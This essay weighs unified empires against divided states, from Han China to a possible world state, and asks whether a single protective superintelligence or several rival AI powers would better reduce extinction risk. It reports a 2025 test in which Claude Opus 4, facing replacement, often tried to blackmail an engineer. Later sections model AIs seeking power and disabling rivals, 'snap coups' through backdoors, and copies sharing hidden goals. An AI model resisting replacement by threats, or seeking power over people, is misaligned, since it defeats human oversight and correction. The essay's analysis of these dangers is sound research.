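The fall of the Later Han shows how destructive a war inside a universal empire could be, though the death toll is poorly known. A peasant rebellion broke out in AD 184, and the court gave regional commanders wide powers to suppress it. In 189 one of them seized the capital and the emperor. The other commanders fought him and then one another. By the 220s three states had replaced the empire.

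China's population fell by more than half between the Han and the late third century, if the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 23 million for the later date is right. Official registers show a larger fall, from more than 50 million people under the Han to about 7 million in the third century, but they counted only people whom tax officials could find. Many had fled or had put themselves under landlords who hid them from the state.

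Neither figure is a death toll for the civil war, because the fall in population also reflects epidemics, famine, lower birth rates and decades of war among the three successor states. An Lushan's rebellion raises the same problem. The count of registered people fell from about 53 million in 755 to about 17 million in 764, and some lists of history's worst wars give the difference, 36 million, as the number of dead. Historians generally regard that as far too high, since the government had lost control of many of the provinces it had previously counted.

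Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than 5 million people each, compared with two in Europe. They warn that all death tolls for premodern wars are highly speculative and use them only as orders of magnitude. War was more frequent in Europe but seldom brought down a whole society, while several of the worst wars in China involved the collapse, or near collapse, of an entire empire.

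### Unified China and divided Europe

Ko and colleagues built a model to explain why China was so often united and what the drawbacks of unity were. In the model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it. Enemies attack from one end or both, and do less damage farther inland. Each state raises taxes, chooses a capital and pays for an army, which gets weaker with distance from the capital. The people revolt if too small a share of them is safe.

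A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose the continent yields 100 a year in taxes, and an army costs the square of its strength. A strong enemy threatens only the northern end, and stopping it takes an army of strength 8, which costs 64. An empire can place its capital near that frontier, pay the 64 and keep 36. If two equal states share the continent, the northern one collects only 50 and cannot pay for that army.

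Now suppose weaker enemies threaten both ends, and stopping them takes a strength of 4 at each. The empire has to defend both ends from a capital in the center. If there were two states instead, with capitals a quarter of the way in from either end, each capital would be half as far from its frontier. The strength an army loses on the way grows with the square of the distance, so their armies would lose only a quarter as much.

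| Enemies | Strength an army loses between the center and either end | One empire pays | Two states pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, at one end | Does not matter, since the capital is at that end | 64 | 64, which the northern state cannot afford |
| Weaker, at both ends | 4 | 64 | 50 |
| Weaker, at both ends | 1 | 25 | 36 |

Unity costs less than division in the last row, where the army stays effective far from its base, but more in the middle row, which Ko and colleagues think is closer to how premodern armies worked. An empire could avoid the problem of distance by keeping a full army at each end, but in their account such empires either behaved like several states or broke up into them, a danger that An Lushan's mutiny illustrates.

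The model also predicts that an empire will protect fewer people than two rival states would. An empire has no reason to keep an army if it has no enemy, and otherwise spends only enough on defense to prevent a revolution. Rival states have to arm against each other, and their armies can also stop outsiders. Division therefore wastes money when no outsiders threaten but leaves more land defended when they invade.

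Ko and colleagues compared nomad attacks with Chinese unity decade by decade from 220 BC to AD 1839. The probability of unity was 1.2 percentage points lower in the decade of an attack and about 2 points higher in the next. Because a united country tends to stay united, the small net gain accumulates, and they estimate that each extra attack raised the probability of unity by 6.3 to 8.3 points in the long run. A different method gave 20 points, but they advise caution because it assumes that drought and flood affected unity only through the nomads.

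Ko and colleagues had no comparable figures for Europe, so their argument about it rests on narrative. Rome faced Persia in the east and Germanic peoples in the north, and Charlemagne's successors faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim raiders on separate fronts. The explanation works less well after 1100, when these threats receded and Europe became even more divided, with 114 states in 1300 compared with 61 in 900. Ko and colleagues suggest that by then independent cities and a powerful Church had made the early fragmentation hard to reverse.

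The model's predictions about taxes and population fit the evidence better. In 1750 the average European paid about 58 grams of silver in tax and the average Chinese subject about 12. China's population grew faster in good times and fell more sharply in bad ones. The fall of the Yuan may have killed up to a quarter of the population, while the Black Death was the only comparable collapse across Europe after Rome. But China was more united than Europe and also faced stronger invaders, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from unity.

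Unity can make each region safer while making total collapse more likely. In a hypothetical example, five provinces under one empire have a 2 percent chance each decade of all collapsing together, while as independent states each has a 10 percent chance of collapsing by itself. Each province is five times safer in the empire. But if the independent states' collapses are unrelated, the chance of losing all five in the same decade is one in 100,000, compared with one in 50 under the empire. Neighboring states share epidemics, droughts and invaders, so the real gap would be smaller.

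Unlike Rome, China also recovered from its collapses. One authority ruled the whole country for 1,008 of the 1,800 years after AD 0. After Rome, no empire held a large part of Europe for more than a few decades. An average lifespan therefore doesn't show whether anyone could rebuild the empire after it fell.

### Empires always had outsiders

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, calculated an "effective" number of states, which gives little weight to tiny ones. Measured by population, this number fell from about a thousand to 15 over five thousand years. Even the largest empires shared the planet with others, and survivors of a collapse could flee to unaffected places or learn from them.

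Outsiders could also attack an empire that had no rivals within its own system. Chinese armies often beat the steppe nomads but could not conquer them, because the nomads had no cities to capture and could retreat across the grasslands with their herds. This changed only when Russia expanded into Central Asia and cut off their retreat, which helped the Qing destroy the last major nomadic empire in 1755. Qing military spending then fell in real terms until the 1850s, much as the model predicts for an empire without enemies. But Britain, which was outside the system the Qing dominated, defeated them in 1842, and the Taiping Rebellion followed eight years later.

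Premodern technology limited how far rulers could send armies and how closely they could watch their governors. The eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies for an 18-day march and three for a 31-day march. A governor several weeks from the capital could hide tax revenue or raise troops before the court heard about it. Better communications and surveillance would remove some of these limits, but a ruler could also use them to prevent reform.

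The lifespan statistics reflect these conditions. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer said that his team had left out states formed after 1800, partly because many still exist and partly because states now work in fundamentally different ways. But he also said in a University of Exeter news release that modern societies should not expect to be immune to the forces that brought down earlier ones. Inequality and scarcity still cause unrest, but nobody has measured whether they shorten the life of a state that has railways, telephones and a modern police force.

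## Does the case for a hegemon support a single protective superintelligence?

A protective superintelligence would have an emperor's power to command, which puts it outside the two best-known theories of polarity. Monteiro excludes hierarchies from his theory. Waltz's theory covers self-help systems, which he thought needed at least two great powers.

The findings about American dominance have the same limit. Wohlforth's account of peace and Monteiro's account of war both depend on what weaker governments decide to do. Those decisions would hardly matter under an authority that could prevent any threat to its supremacy. So neither the low level of great-power war after 1990 nor the invasion of Iraq is evidence for or against a singleton.

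Monteiro's theory applies to an attempt to become a singleton, and would stop applying only if the attempt succeeded. He classes a sustained effort to control large areas of the world directly as the most ambitious form of offensive dominance, which he expects to cause wars.

### An argument from international relations theory

A different argument starts from what theorists expect to replace anarchy. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, defend the idea that humanity is passing through a few unusually dangerous centuries, after which extinction risk will fall permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that risk never fell, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 percent. Jebari and Adler think it will fall, and their argument has four premises:

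1. Several leading theories of international relations imply that a world system of governance will probably emerge.
2. Such a system would greatly reduce extinction risk.
3. It would last.
4. It would emerge within a few centuries rather than a few millennia.

They use "world system of governance" to mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, and so would a voluntary union of sovereign countries. This category only partly overlaps with Bostrom's singleton. A worldwide version of the European Union might qualify even if it could not overrule a determined member and so was not a singleton, while an AI that ruled by force alone would be a singleton without qualifying.

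### Do the theories predict a world authority?

After 1945, some realists expected a world state. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that alone controlled them. But the most influential realists since then, Waltz and Mearsheimer, expected anarchy to continue. Mearsheimer argues that states use institutions as tools and will not submit to one that serves a rival. He also argues that oceans make it too hard for any state to conquer distant regions.

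Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by listing technologies that reach across them, such as nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-endurance drones and cyberattacks. They leave the point about institutions to liberal theorists, although it is harder for them to answer, because being able to reach a distant country does not give that country a reason to accept a common government.

Daniel Deudney, the realist they rely on most, does not propose a world state either. He wants any use of nuclear weapons to require the agreement of several separate authorities, so that none could use them alone or gather all the power. This arrangement might end anarchy, but by dividing the control that a singleton would concentrate.

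Liberal theorists do not fit much better. Keohane tried to explain how states could cooperate with nobody in charge, which makes a world authority less necessary. Francis Fukuyama, who argued that liberal democracy had defeated rival ideologies, still expected history to end in a world of sovereign states. Jebari and Adler combine these theories with the claim that trade makes war too costly. They expect trade, institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until countries are too closely tied together to fight.

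They argue that this could take centuries rather than millennia, citing new institutions such as the International Criminal Court and the growth of trade from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. Neither trend is steady. Trade had already reached about 60 percent by 2008, and China, Russia and the United States do not belong to the court.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

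Alexander Wendt comes closest to supplying the prediction. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes him as perhaps the most influential American scholar in the field. He is a constructivist, who thinks shared ideas and identities shape what states want. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. To form one, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own armies, laws and cultures, and the world state would not need a single leader.

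He argues that under anarchy, states that fear one another compete to develop better arms, so war becomes more destructive over time. States that could once absorb an attack are now fragile, which gives them a growing reason to pool their security.

Wendt does not think this pressure is enough, for two reasons. Nuclear deterrence makes anarchy bearable, because an attacker cannot expect to survive a nuclear war, and governments may prefer a standoff to giving up sovereignty. States that distrust one another may also fail to create a common power even if it would make them all safer.

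He therefore adds a second motive, recognition. People want others to acknowledge them as having rights, both as individuals and as members of a group, and they sometimes risk their lives for it. Wendt follows the German philosopher Hegel in arguing that unequal recognition does not last. Suppressing people who demand recognition takes a lot of resources, and rulers gain little from being acknowledged by people they despise. A conqueror could therefore unite the world, but subjects denied recognition would eventually try to break away, so only a world state that recognized everyone would be stable.

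Wendt guesses that a world state will take one or two centuries to form, though he says his argument doesn't depend on that timing. As historical evidence, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. On average, the number halved every 260 years. At that rate, getting from 200 to one would take about two thousand more years. By Taagepera's measure, which gives little weight to tiny states, it would take more than three thousand. Recently, the number of states has risen as colonies became independent.

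Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that a constructivist cannot call any outcome inevitable, because people can change the structures they live in and history can move backward as well as forward. Wendt allows for setbacks but claims that every step back will eventually lead to two steps forward, which is almost impossible to refute without a time limit. Wendt also concedes that unequal orders have lasted for long periods, and that people may want recognition without being aware of it.

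These objections refute the claim that the leading theories predict a world authority, but not the weaker claim that one is possible and perhaps more likely as weapons improve. Wendt himself noted that liberal forecasts depend on trade, institutions and democracy continuing to spread, and that Deudney argued only that integration was probable.

### Would a world authority reduce extinction risk?

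Jebari and Adler's case for a benefit is stronger than their forecast. They argue that only a war between great powers is likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to cause a nuclear winter that could end humanity. They doubt that a war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would do so. A world authority that prevented great-power war would therefore remove the most dangerous kind of war.

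Rivalry can also be dangerous without war. The Soviet Union built a biological weapons program that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 the program accidentally released anthrax spores. States take such risks when they fear that caution might let a rival get ahead.

The third benefit is easier cooperation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded tests and protective equipment and withheld data. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that in a world without trust, even a defense against asteroids could add to the danger, because a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one toward it. Governments spent $2.4 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and a world authority could put some of that budget toward other risks.

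The philosopher David Thorstad argued that the gain from a world government would be modest. The United States has 4.2 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason as the American government to prevent human extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit comes from ending rivalry between states. This is a good answer because an arms race can endanger everyone even if each government in it cares a great deal about survival.

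Part of the result is true by definition, since a system only counts as world governance if it makes war between states much less likely. Someone would still have to show that an AI in authority would do this. A world state can also have a civil war, which is how several of China's united dynasties ended.

Jebari and Adler count a slower, safer AI race among the benefits of a world authority, and they cite writers who consider AI the largest extinction risk. To provide that benefit, the authority has to exist before anyone builds a superintelligence. A protective superintelligence could stop people from building a hostile AI later, but it could not protect them from the dangers of its own development.

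They also limit their argument to extinction, so a permanent tyranny that kept everyone alive would count as a success by their measure, although it would be an existential catastrophe.

The effect also depends on when the system begins and how long it lasts. The table uses Ord's figure of one in six per century and an assumed 1 percent under a world authority.

| World authority | Chance of surviving a thousand years |
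|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Begins after 200 years and is permanent | 64% |
| Begins after 200 years and lasts 300 | 27% |
| Begins after 800 years and is permanent | 23% |

An authority that lasted three centuries, about the average for the empires Ciliberti lists, would add only 11 percentage points. Jebari and Adler's evidence that the system would last is that Wendt, Fukuyama and Deudney expected their own versions to be stable. None of those versions has existed, and Deudney's reasoning holds only while all the powers that matter are on Earth.

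### What an AI would keep from a hegemon

Superintelligence could change the answer on durability. It would also change the other mechanisms that make leading states useful, costly or temporary.

| Mechanism | A leading state | A protective superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Motive for keeping order | Gains from order in proportion to its size | Keeps order only if its goals include human safety |
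| Enforcement | Partial, since strong states can resist | Complete, if it can disarm everyone |
| Uneven growth | Rivals catch up | Rivals fail to catch up, if its lead feeds on itself or it can stop them |
| Overextension | Rising costs force retreat | Costs are lower, so less forces a retreat |
| Resistance by weaker states | They arm, find allies or wait | Little prospect of success |
| Succession and revolt | Frequent cause of collapse | No ruler has to die, but whoever can alter the AI can take over |

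### Motives

A leading state's exporters need open markets and its banks need solvent borrowers, so even a selfish leader has reason to do much of what other countries want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* recounts a medieval version of the argument. The Italian poet Dante argued that a monarch who owned the whole Earth would want nothing more and could keep the peace among lesser kings. Dante's monarch was human, but an AI with open-ended goals might never have enough energy or computing power, and it might want the land that people live on.

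An AI would not need customers or allies. In the public-goods example, a state would provide order on its own only if it had more than 40 percent of the system. An AI of any size would do so if its goals gave human benefits more than 40 percent of their full weight. An AI that gave them full weight would also provide the further improvement that a state with half the system refused, while one that gave them no weight would provide nothing, even if it controlled the whole world.

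Hegemonic stability theory therefore offers no reason to expect a superintelligence to be benevolent. Its benevolence would depend on alignment, the match between its goals and what people want from it, rather than on self-interest. Amadori and colleagues say the dominance and extinction doctrines disagree mainly about control of the AI. In 2025 tests that they cite, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it and was having an affair, and the model often tried to blackmail him.

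### Enforcement

Nuclear weapons let some states defy a hegemon, but supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. Amadori and colleagues include "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy, in their list of military uses of AI. If all this worked, nuclear deterrence would no longer make anarchy bearable, and one of Wendt's two obstacles to a world state would disappear.

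The other obstacle was that mistrustful states may never agree to create a common power. Wendt adds that this power's soldiers and police would be armed and might fear one another, with no higher authority to protect them. This fear would largely disappear if every enforcing machine ran the same program with the same goals. Such an AI could also make credible threats. In Eichengreen's model, a large country that punishes a small one also hurts itself, because it shares in the damage to the system. An AI with no trade to lose could punish with little harm to itself.

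An AI this strong could hold states to their bargains, which would remove the commitment problem behind preventive wars, but nobody could make the AI keep its own promises. People would have to decide whether to trust it while they could still stop it, because it would later be too strong to punish. Reliable methods for reading an AI's goals would help them decide. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bet that such methods could diagnose problems in very advanced systems within five to ten years. In the same essay, as Amadori and colleagues note, he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

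### Uneven growth and durability

Hegemons decline when others grow faster. A state with half the world's output, growing at 2 percent a year while everyone else grows at 3, falls to a 40 percent share in about 42 years. If the growth rates are reversed, its share rises to 60 percent in the same time. Gilpin's cycle of leadership and war depends on whether the hegemon or the rest of the world grows faster.

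The dominance doctrine expects the leader to grow faster. Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he also said it was unclear whether it would last. Rivals might steal or copy the leader's models, or catch up if a shortage of chips or electricity slowed progress. Supporters of the doctrine answer that AI could design better chips and speed up their production.

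A singleton would not need to outgrow its rivals, because it could stop them from forming. How long it lasted would then depend on how long it could keep its own goals and abilities intact. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the work people do, would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

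The argument starts from how human institutions drift from their purposes. Founders die, successors interpret the rules differently, and officials serve themselves. A digital system can store its goals exactly, make many copies and correct any copy that differs from the rest. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given period, and the system follows the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same period is about 1 in 3,400. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000.

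These figures assume that the copies fail independently. But a flaw in the original would be in every copy, and a hacker who could alter one might be able to alter all of them. Copying also preserves any mistakes in the goals. A million years is roughly 3,400 times as long as the average empire on Ciliberti's list lasted, so no existing institution provides a useful test.

The argument is about what would be possible, and it applies to bad goals as well as good ones. The essay *what is lock in* gives Riedel's definition, under which the values of a singleton run by such an AI are locked in if they do not change over time. Decline limits how long a hegemon's mistakes can last, but a singleton with locked-in goals would have no such limit.

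Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* estimates a more than one-in-three chance that AI will set off an explosion of technical progress starting within ten years. If it did, many new ways of making power last might arrive in quick succession. The paper adds that how people first divided up other star systems would strongly affect who held them later. Space colonies would also make uneven growth possible again, because an AI on Earth might not be able to stop a colony many light-years away from overtaking it.

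### Overextension and resistance

Distance made empires expensive to defend. In the simplified version of Ko and colleagues' model, one empire guarding two frontiers spends less than two states would only if its armies lose little strength on the way. If they lose none, the empire spends 16, while two states would spend 32 in total. AI-run weapons and surveillance might lose almost no strength over distance, although they would still need factories, fuel and electricity.

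The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan partly because Americans would not accept the casualties and expense of staying. Casualties and expense have often limited what powerful states try to control, including things they had no good reason to control. A singleton that could enforce its rules with almost no losses or expense would lack this limit, and its goals would be the main restraint on it.

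Weaker states also restrain a hegemon by forming alliances, arming or refusing to cooperate. A singleton would remove most of these options, and with them the usual protection against a leader that starts to abuse its position.

Wendt's theory implies that an empire that denies people recognition eventually breaks up, but an AI could undermine both of his reasons for expecting this. It could make suppression easy, and it might not care whether its subjects respected it. Wendt argues that unequal orders survive because people fear for their lives, accept a low place and find it hard to organize a revolt. A machine that could monitor everyone's messages and shape what people learned would strengthen all three. The theory also gives little support to hopes for a good AI ruler. In Wendt's world state, the members recognize one another as equals, and it is unclear whether people could have that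 relationship with a protector they could not remove or overrule.

### Succession and revolt

An AI doesn't have to die, so it could avoid the disputed successions that weakened Rome and several Chinese dynasties. It would still need new hardware and probably new versions of its software. Each replacement would be a kind of succession, because the new version's goals might differ slightly from the old one's.

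If people kept control of the AI, the old problem would return in a more severe form. Amadori and colleagues describe the danger of a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to overturn every political and military authority. An engineer or a hacker could put a hidden backdoor in the system. A general who rebelled against the Tang court had to keep an army loyal for years, while someone with a backdoor might need only a single instruction. Elected leaders who controlled the AI could also escape the checks of courts and legislatures.

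Protecting against a snap coup therefore makes it harder to correct a faulty AI. If nobody can change the AI's goals, nobody can seize it that way, but nobody can repair a mistake either. If a few people can change them, the order's stability depends on those people continuing to agree. Requiring many separate groups to approve a change, much as Deudney proposed for nuclear weapons, might reduce both dangers, but it would also let any one group block a necessary repair.

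### Does the danger lie in the attempt?

Critics of the race for AI dominance argue that seeking hegemony through AI makes the worst outcomes more likely. A bid for supremacy alarms rivals, who speed up their own programs and cut corners on safety. A leader unsure that its lead will last has reason to use force while it can. A military AI that then escaped control would already have weapons and access to other countries' systems. Jebari and Adler's account of security competition supports this view, since they describe rivalry as one reason states develop dangerous technology carelessly.

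These are dangers of the attempt, and a finished singleton would have no rivals left to race, but nobody can reach the finished order without the attempt. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 15 percent if nobody tries. Suppose also that an attempt has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way, a 50 percent chance of producing a protective order with only a 1 percent risk afterward, and a 30 percent chance of failing harmlessly and leaving the 15 percent risk in place. The total risk is then 25 percent, even though the finished order would carry only one-fifteenth of the original risk. If the ratio of success to harmless failure stayed at 5 to 3, the attempt would reduce the total risk only if its chance of causing a catastrophe on the way were below about 9 percent.

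How the order comes about may also affect how it behaves. Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to grow out of trade, shared institutions or mutual recognition, each of which gives many countries a say in its rules. The winner of an AI race would choose the AI's goals in secret and in a hurry, with military uses in mind. Some supporters of the dominance doctrine hope to avoid this by having a coalition of democracies take the lead and then offer China and others the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on their AI programs. The offer would work only if governments that were falling further behind believed the coalition would keep its promise when they could no longer enforce it.

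## Does the case for a balance of power support a world of many AI powers?

The main alternative to a single protective superintelligence is a world in which several states, companies or AI systems hold advanced AI and none can overpower the others. This would avoid a singleton's worst flaw, which is that an error in one ruler's goals binds everyone. But theorists who favor a balance of power drew their evidence from states. States could check one another partly because of four conditions that advanced AI might weaken.

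| Condition | How it helped states | How AI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals changed slowly | Governments often saw a rising power coming for decades | AI that improves AI could open a wide gap within months |
| Governments could estimate strength | They counted troops, ships and missiles | Nobody can count an AI's skill |
| Conquest was expensive | Attackers lost armies and, later, risked nuclear retaliation | Cyberattacks might disable a rival cheaply |
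| Threatened states had time to respond | Coalitions could take years to form | A leader might finish before its rivals agreed to act |

Even states that had these advantages sometimes lost. Qin's neighbors had most of a century to stop it and failed.

It also matters who the AI powers are. Two companies in one country are subject to a government that can fine them, break them up or seize their computers, so they compete in a market under a higher authority. Their rivalry would become a balance of power in the international sense only if their AI grew too strong for the government to control.

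### How quickly could a lead grow?

Suppose one developer's AI becomes good enough to design better AI, and a rival's AI reaches the same point six months later. If both then improve in the same way, the leader's advantage depends on how much its AI can improve in six months.

| How each AI improves | Leader's ability as a multiple of the rival's after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 64 | 64 |
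| Doubles every three months | 4 | 4 |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gains the same amount each month | 2 | 1.1 |

The lead is overwhelming only in the top row. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) writes that for a lead to become overwhelming, an AI's ability must double in much less time than the leader's head start. He doubts that it will. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a developer in a close race would complete only a few rounds of improvement before its rival caught up. Developers also have to double their training resources for each further reduction of the same size in a model's errors. More chips and electricity take months or years to obtain, however clever the AI is.

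Millidge mentions one trend that seems to go against diminishing returns. The power of computer chips grew exponentially for decades, and he does not think that spending on chip research grew exponentially throughout. But economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated in 2020 that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so chip research may also have diminishing returns. AI could still improve faster if AIs can learn new skills without a developer training a new model, and Millidge is only weakly inclined to think that a runaway lead won't happen.

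### Can governments tell who is ahead?

A slow race could still be dangerous if governments did not know who was winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as analysts count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Inspectors can count computer chips, but a state's AI capacity only partly depends on how many it has. A state with half a million chips could do more than a state with a million if it got three times as much work from each chip.

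Secret cyberattacks add to the uncertainty. A government may enter a crisis without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems, and both sides may expect to win.

Fast growth also makes governments afraid of being overtaken. If a small gap could become decisive within a year, the trailing state faces the most severe form of the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues add that these fears can be dangerous even when they are mistaken. A state that wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it may still strike first in a crisis.

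### Would conquest still be expensive?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason a weaker great power can refuse a stronger one's demands. AI might undermine them by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defense that stopped every warhead. Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues in reply that countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a nuclear state could fall years behind in AI and still be too dangerous to attack.

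Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military ability suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and also broke nuclear deterrence.

Attacks on computers might be much cheaper than invasions. Suppose a network has 100 hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is a 1 percent chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds and repairs 95 flaws, an attacker that finds one will get through 5 percent of the time, but an attacker that finds ten will get through 42 percent of the time. In a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use similar reasoning to suggest that the attacker has the edge when both sides invest little and that the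 defender may gain it when both invest heavily.

### One AI against several

Their paper is about AIs that seek power for themselves. In the simplest model, one AI reaches the point where it can act alone, and a second reaches it later. The leader prepares an attack that would disable the other permanently, while the laggard prepares a defense that would stop any attack. The leader ends up alone if

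attack time < lag + defense time.

The time each AI took to develop doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same for both. If an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 3 and the laggard is 15 days behind, the laggard is safe on day 18, 12 days before the attack comes.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for uncertainty by drawing each of the three times from a bell curve. In one of their cases, the averages are the ones just given, and the standard deviations are 3 days for the attack, 1 for the defense and 3 for the lag (assuming the unit is days). Lag plus defense time minus attack time averages −12, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 9), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the result is above zero, which has a probability of about 0.003. Varying only the average lag gives the other rows below.

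| Average lag | Lag + defense − attack, on average | Chance that the leader ends up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | −12 | 0.3% |
| 20 days | −7 | 5% |
| 25 days | −2 | 32% |
| 30 days | 3 | 75% |
| 40 days | 13 | More than 99% |

Small differences in the lag change the results a great deal, partly because the standard deviations are so small. If they were 10 days for the attack and 6 days for the lag, the chance in the top row would rise from 0.3 percent to about 15 percent. Nobody knows any of these times, so the model is useful mainly for seeing which quantities affect the results.

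More rivals make it harder for a leader to rule alone, because it has to defeat every one of them. If it had an 80 percent chance against each of five rivals and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating them all would be 33 percent. But if all five ran the same software, one flaw might let the leader defeat them together. An AI unsure whether it was ahead would also have more reason to defend itself, since another might already be preparing to attack it.

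The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a laggard would gain nothing by making concessions, because the leader could take them and attack anyway. They acknowledge that the leader might keep an agreement if it had enough to gain from trade, which would make it more likely that several AIs survive.

### When would balancing come too late?

Each AI in that model defends itself alone. A coalition needs more time than a lone defender, because its members have to notice the danger, put their quarrels aside and act together. A 2026 online essay, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, treats this delay as decisive. It argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if its power becomes self-sustaining before the actors it threatens can coordinate against it. The essay attributes the defeats of Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan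 to expansion that slowed down and gave their enemies time to combine.

A coalition can take years to form and defeat a strong state, as it did in the Second World War. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, but Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were not all at war with it until December 1941, 27 months later. They then took another 41 months to defeat it. If a leading AI power doubled its strength relative to its rivals every six months, its relative strength would grow about 23-fold in 27 months.

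The case is also less encouraging than it looks, because Germany brought in two of the three by invading the Soviet Union and declaring war on the United States. A company or government that gained power through research, sales and contracts would not have to attack anyone, so its rivals might never have such a clear reason to unite.

According to the essay, a hegemon is much less likely if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years. The essay recommends watching companies' revenue growth and countries' shares of AI computing power. Both can be measured, but neither would show when someone was about to cross the threshold, because nobody knows where it is.

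A reader who commented on the essay raised a further problem. Large organizations have usually become harder to manage as they grow, which limits their power, but copies of one AI might coordinate much better than people do, or than AIs from competing companies.

Poles would be harder to count if governments relied on copies of the same AI. Ten governments using one developer's AI would appear to be ten AI powers. But if the copies shared a hidden goal, or the developer could give them secret instructions, the world might really have only one AI power.

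### Does racing for supremacy defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman criticize the race for superintelligence while granting its supporters' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then have reason to attack the leader's data centers before the project was finished. The leader could avoid provoking an attack by keeping its progress secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. If spies could steal the results, the lead would disappear. Even a state that avoided both attack and theft might lose control of its AI or fall to a coup by the few people who commanded the AI.

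They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The payoffs to one state, on an arbitrary scale, are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs here follow Katzke and Futerman's description. Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. With the payoffs as described, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

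Another example in the paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The argument for cooperation is therefore weaker for leaders who are more confident that they can control their own project.

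A false belief that the other side is racing could start a race that neither wanted. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. Inspections that showed each side what the other was building would reduce this danger, and Katzke and Futerman think they are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI.

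### Could states deter one another's AI projects?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no state would make a bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project through sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Their ladder of responses starts with espionage and moves on to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply come next, followed by missile strikes and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. They think a project would be hard to protect. No current defense can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data center above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still damage it.

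To maintain this kind of deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

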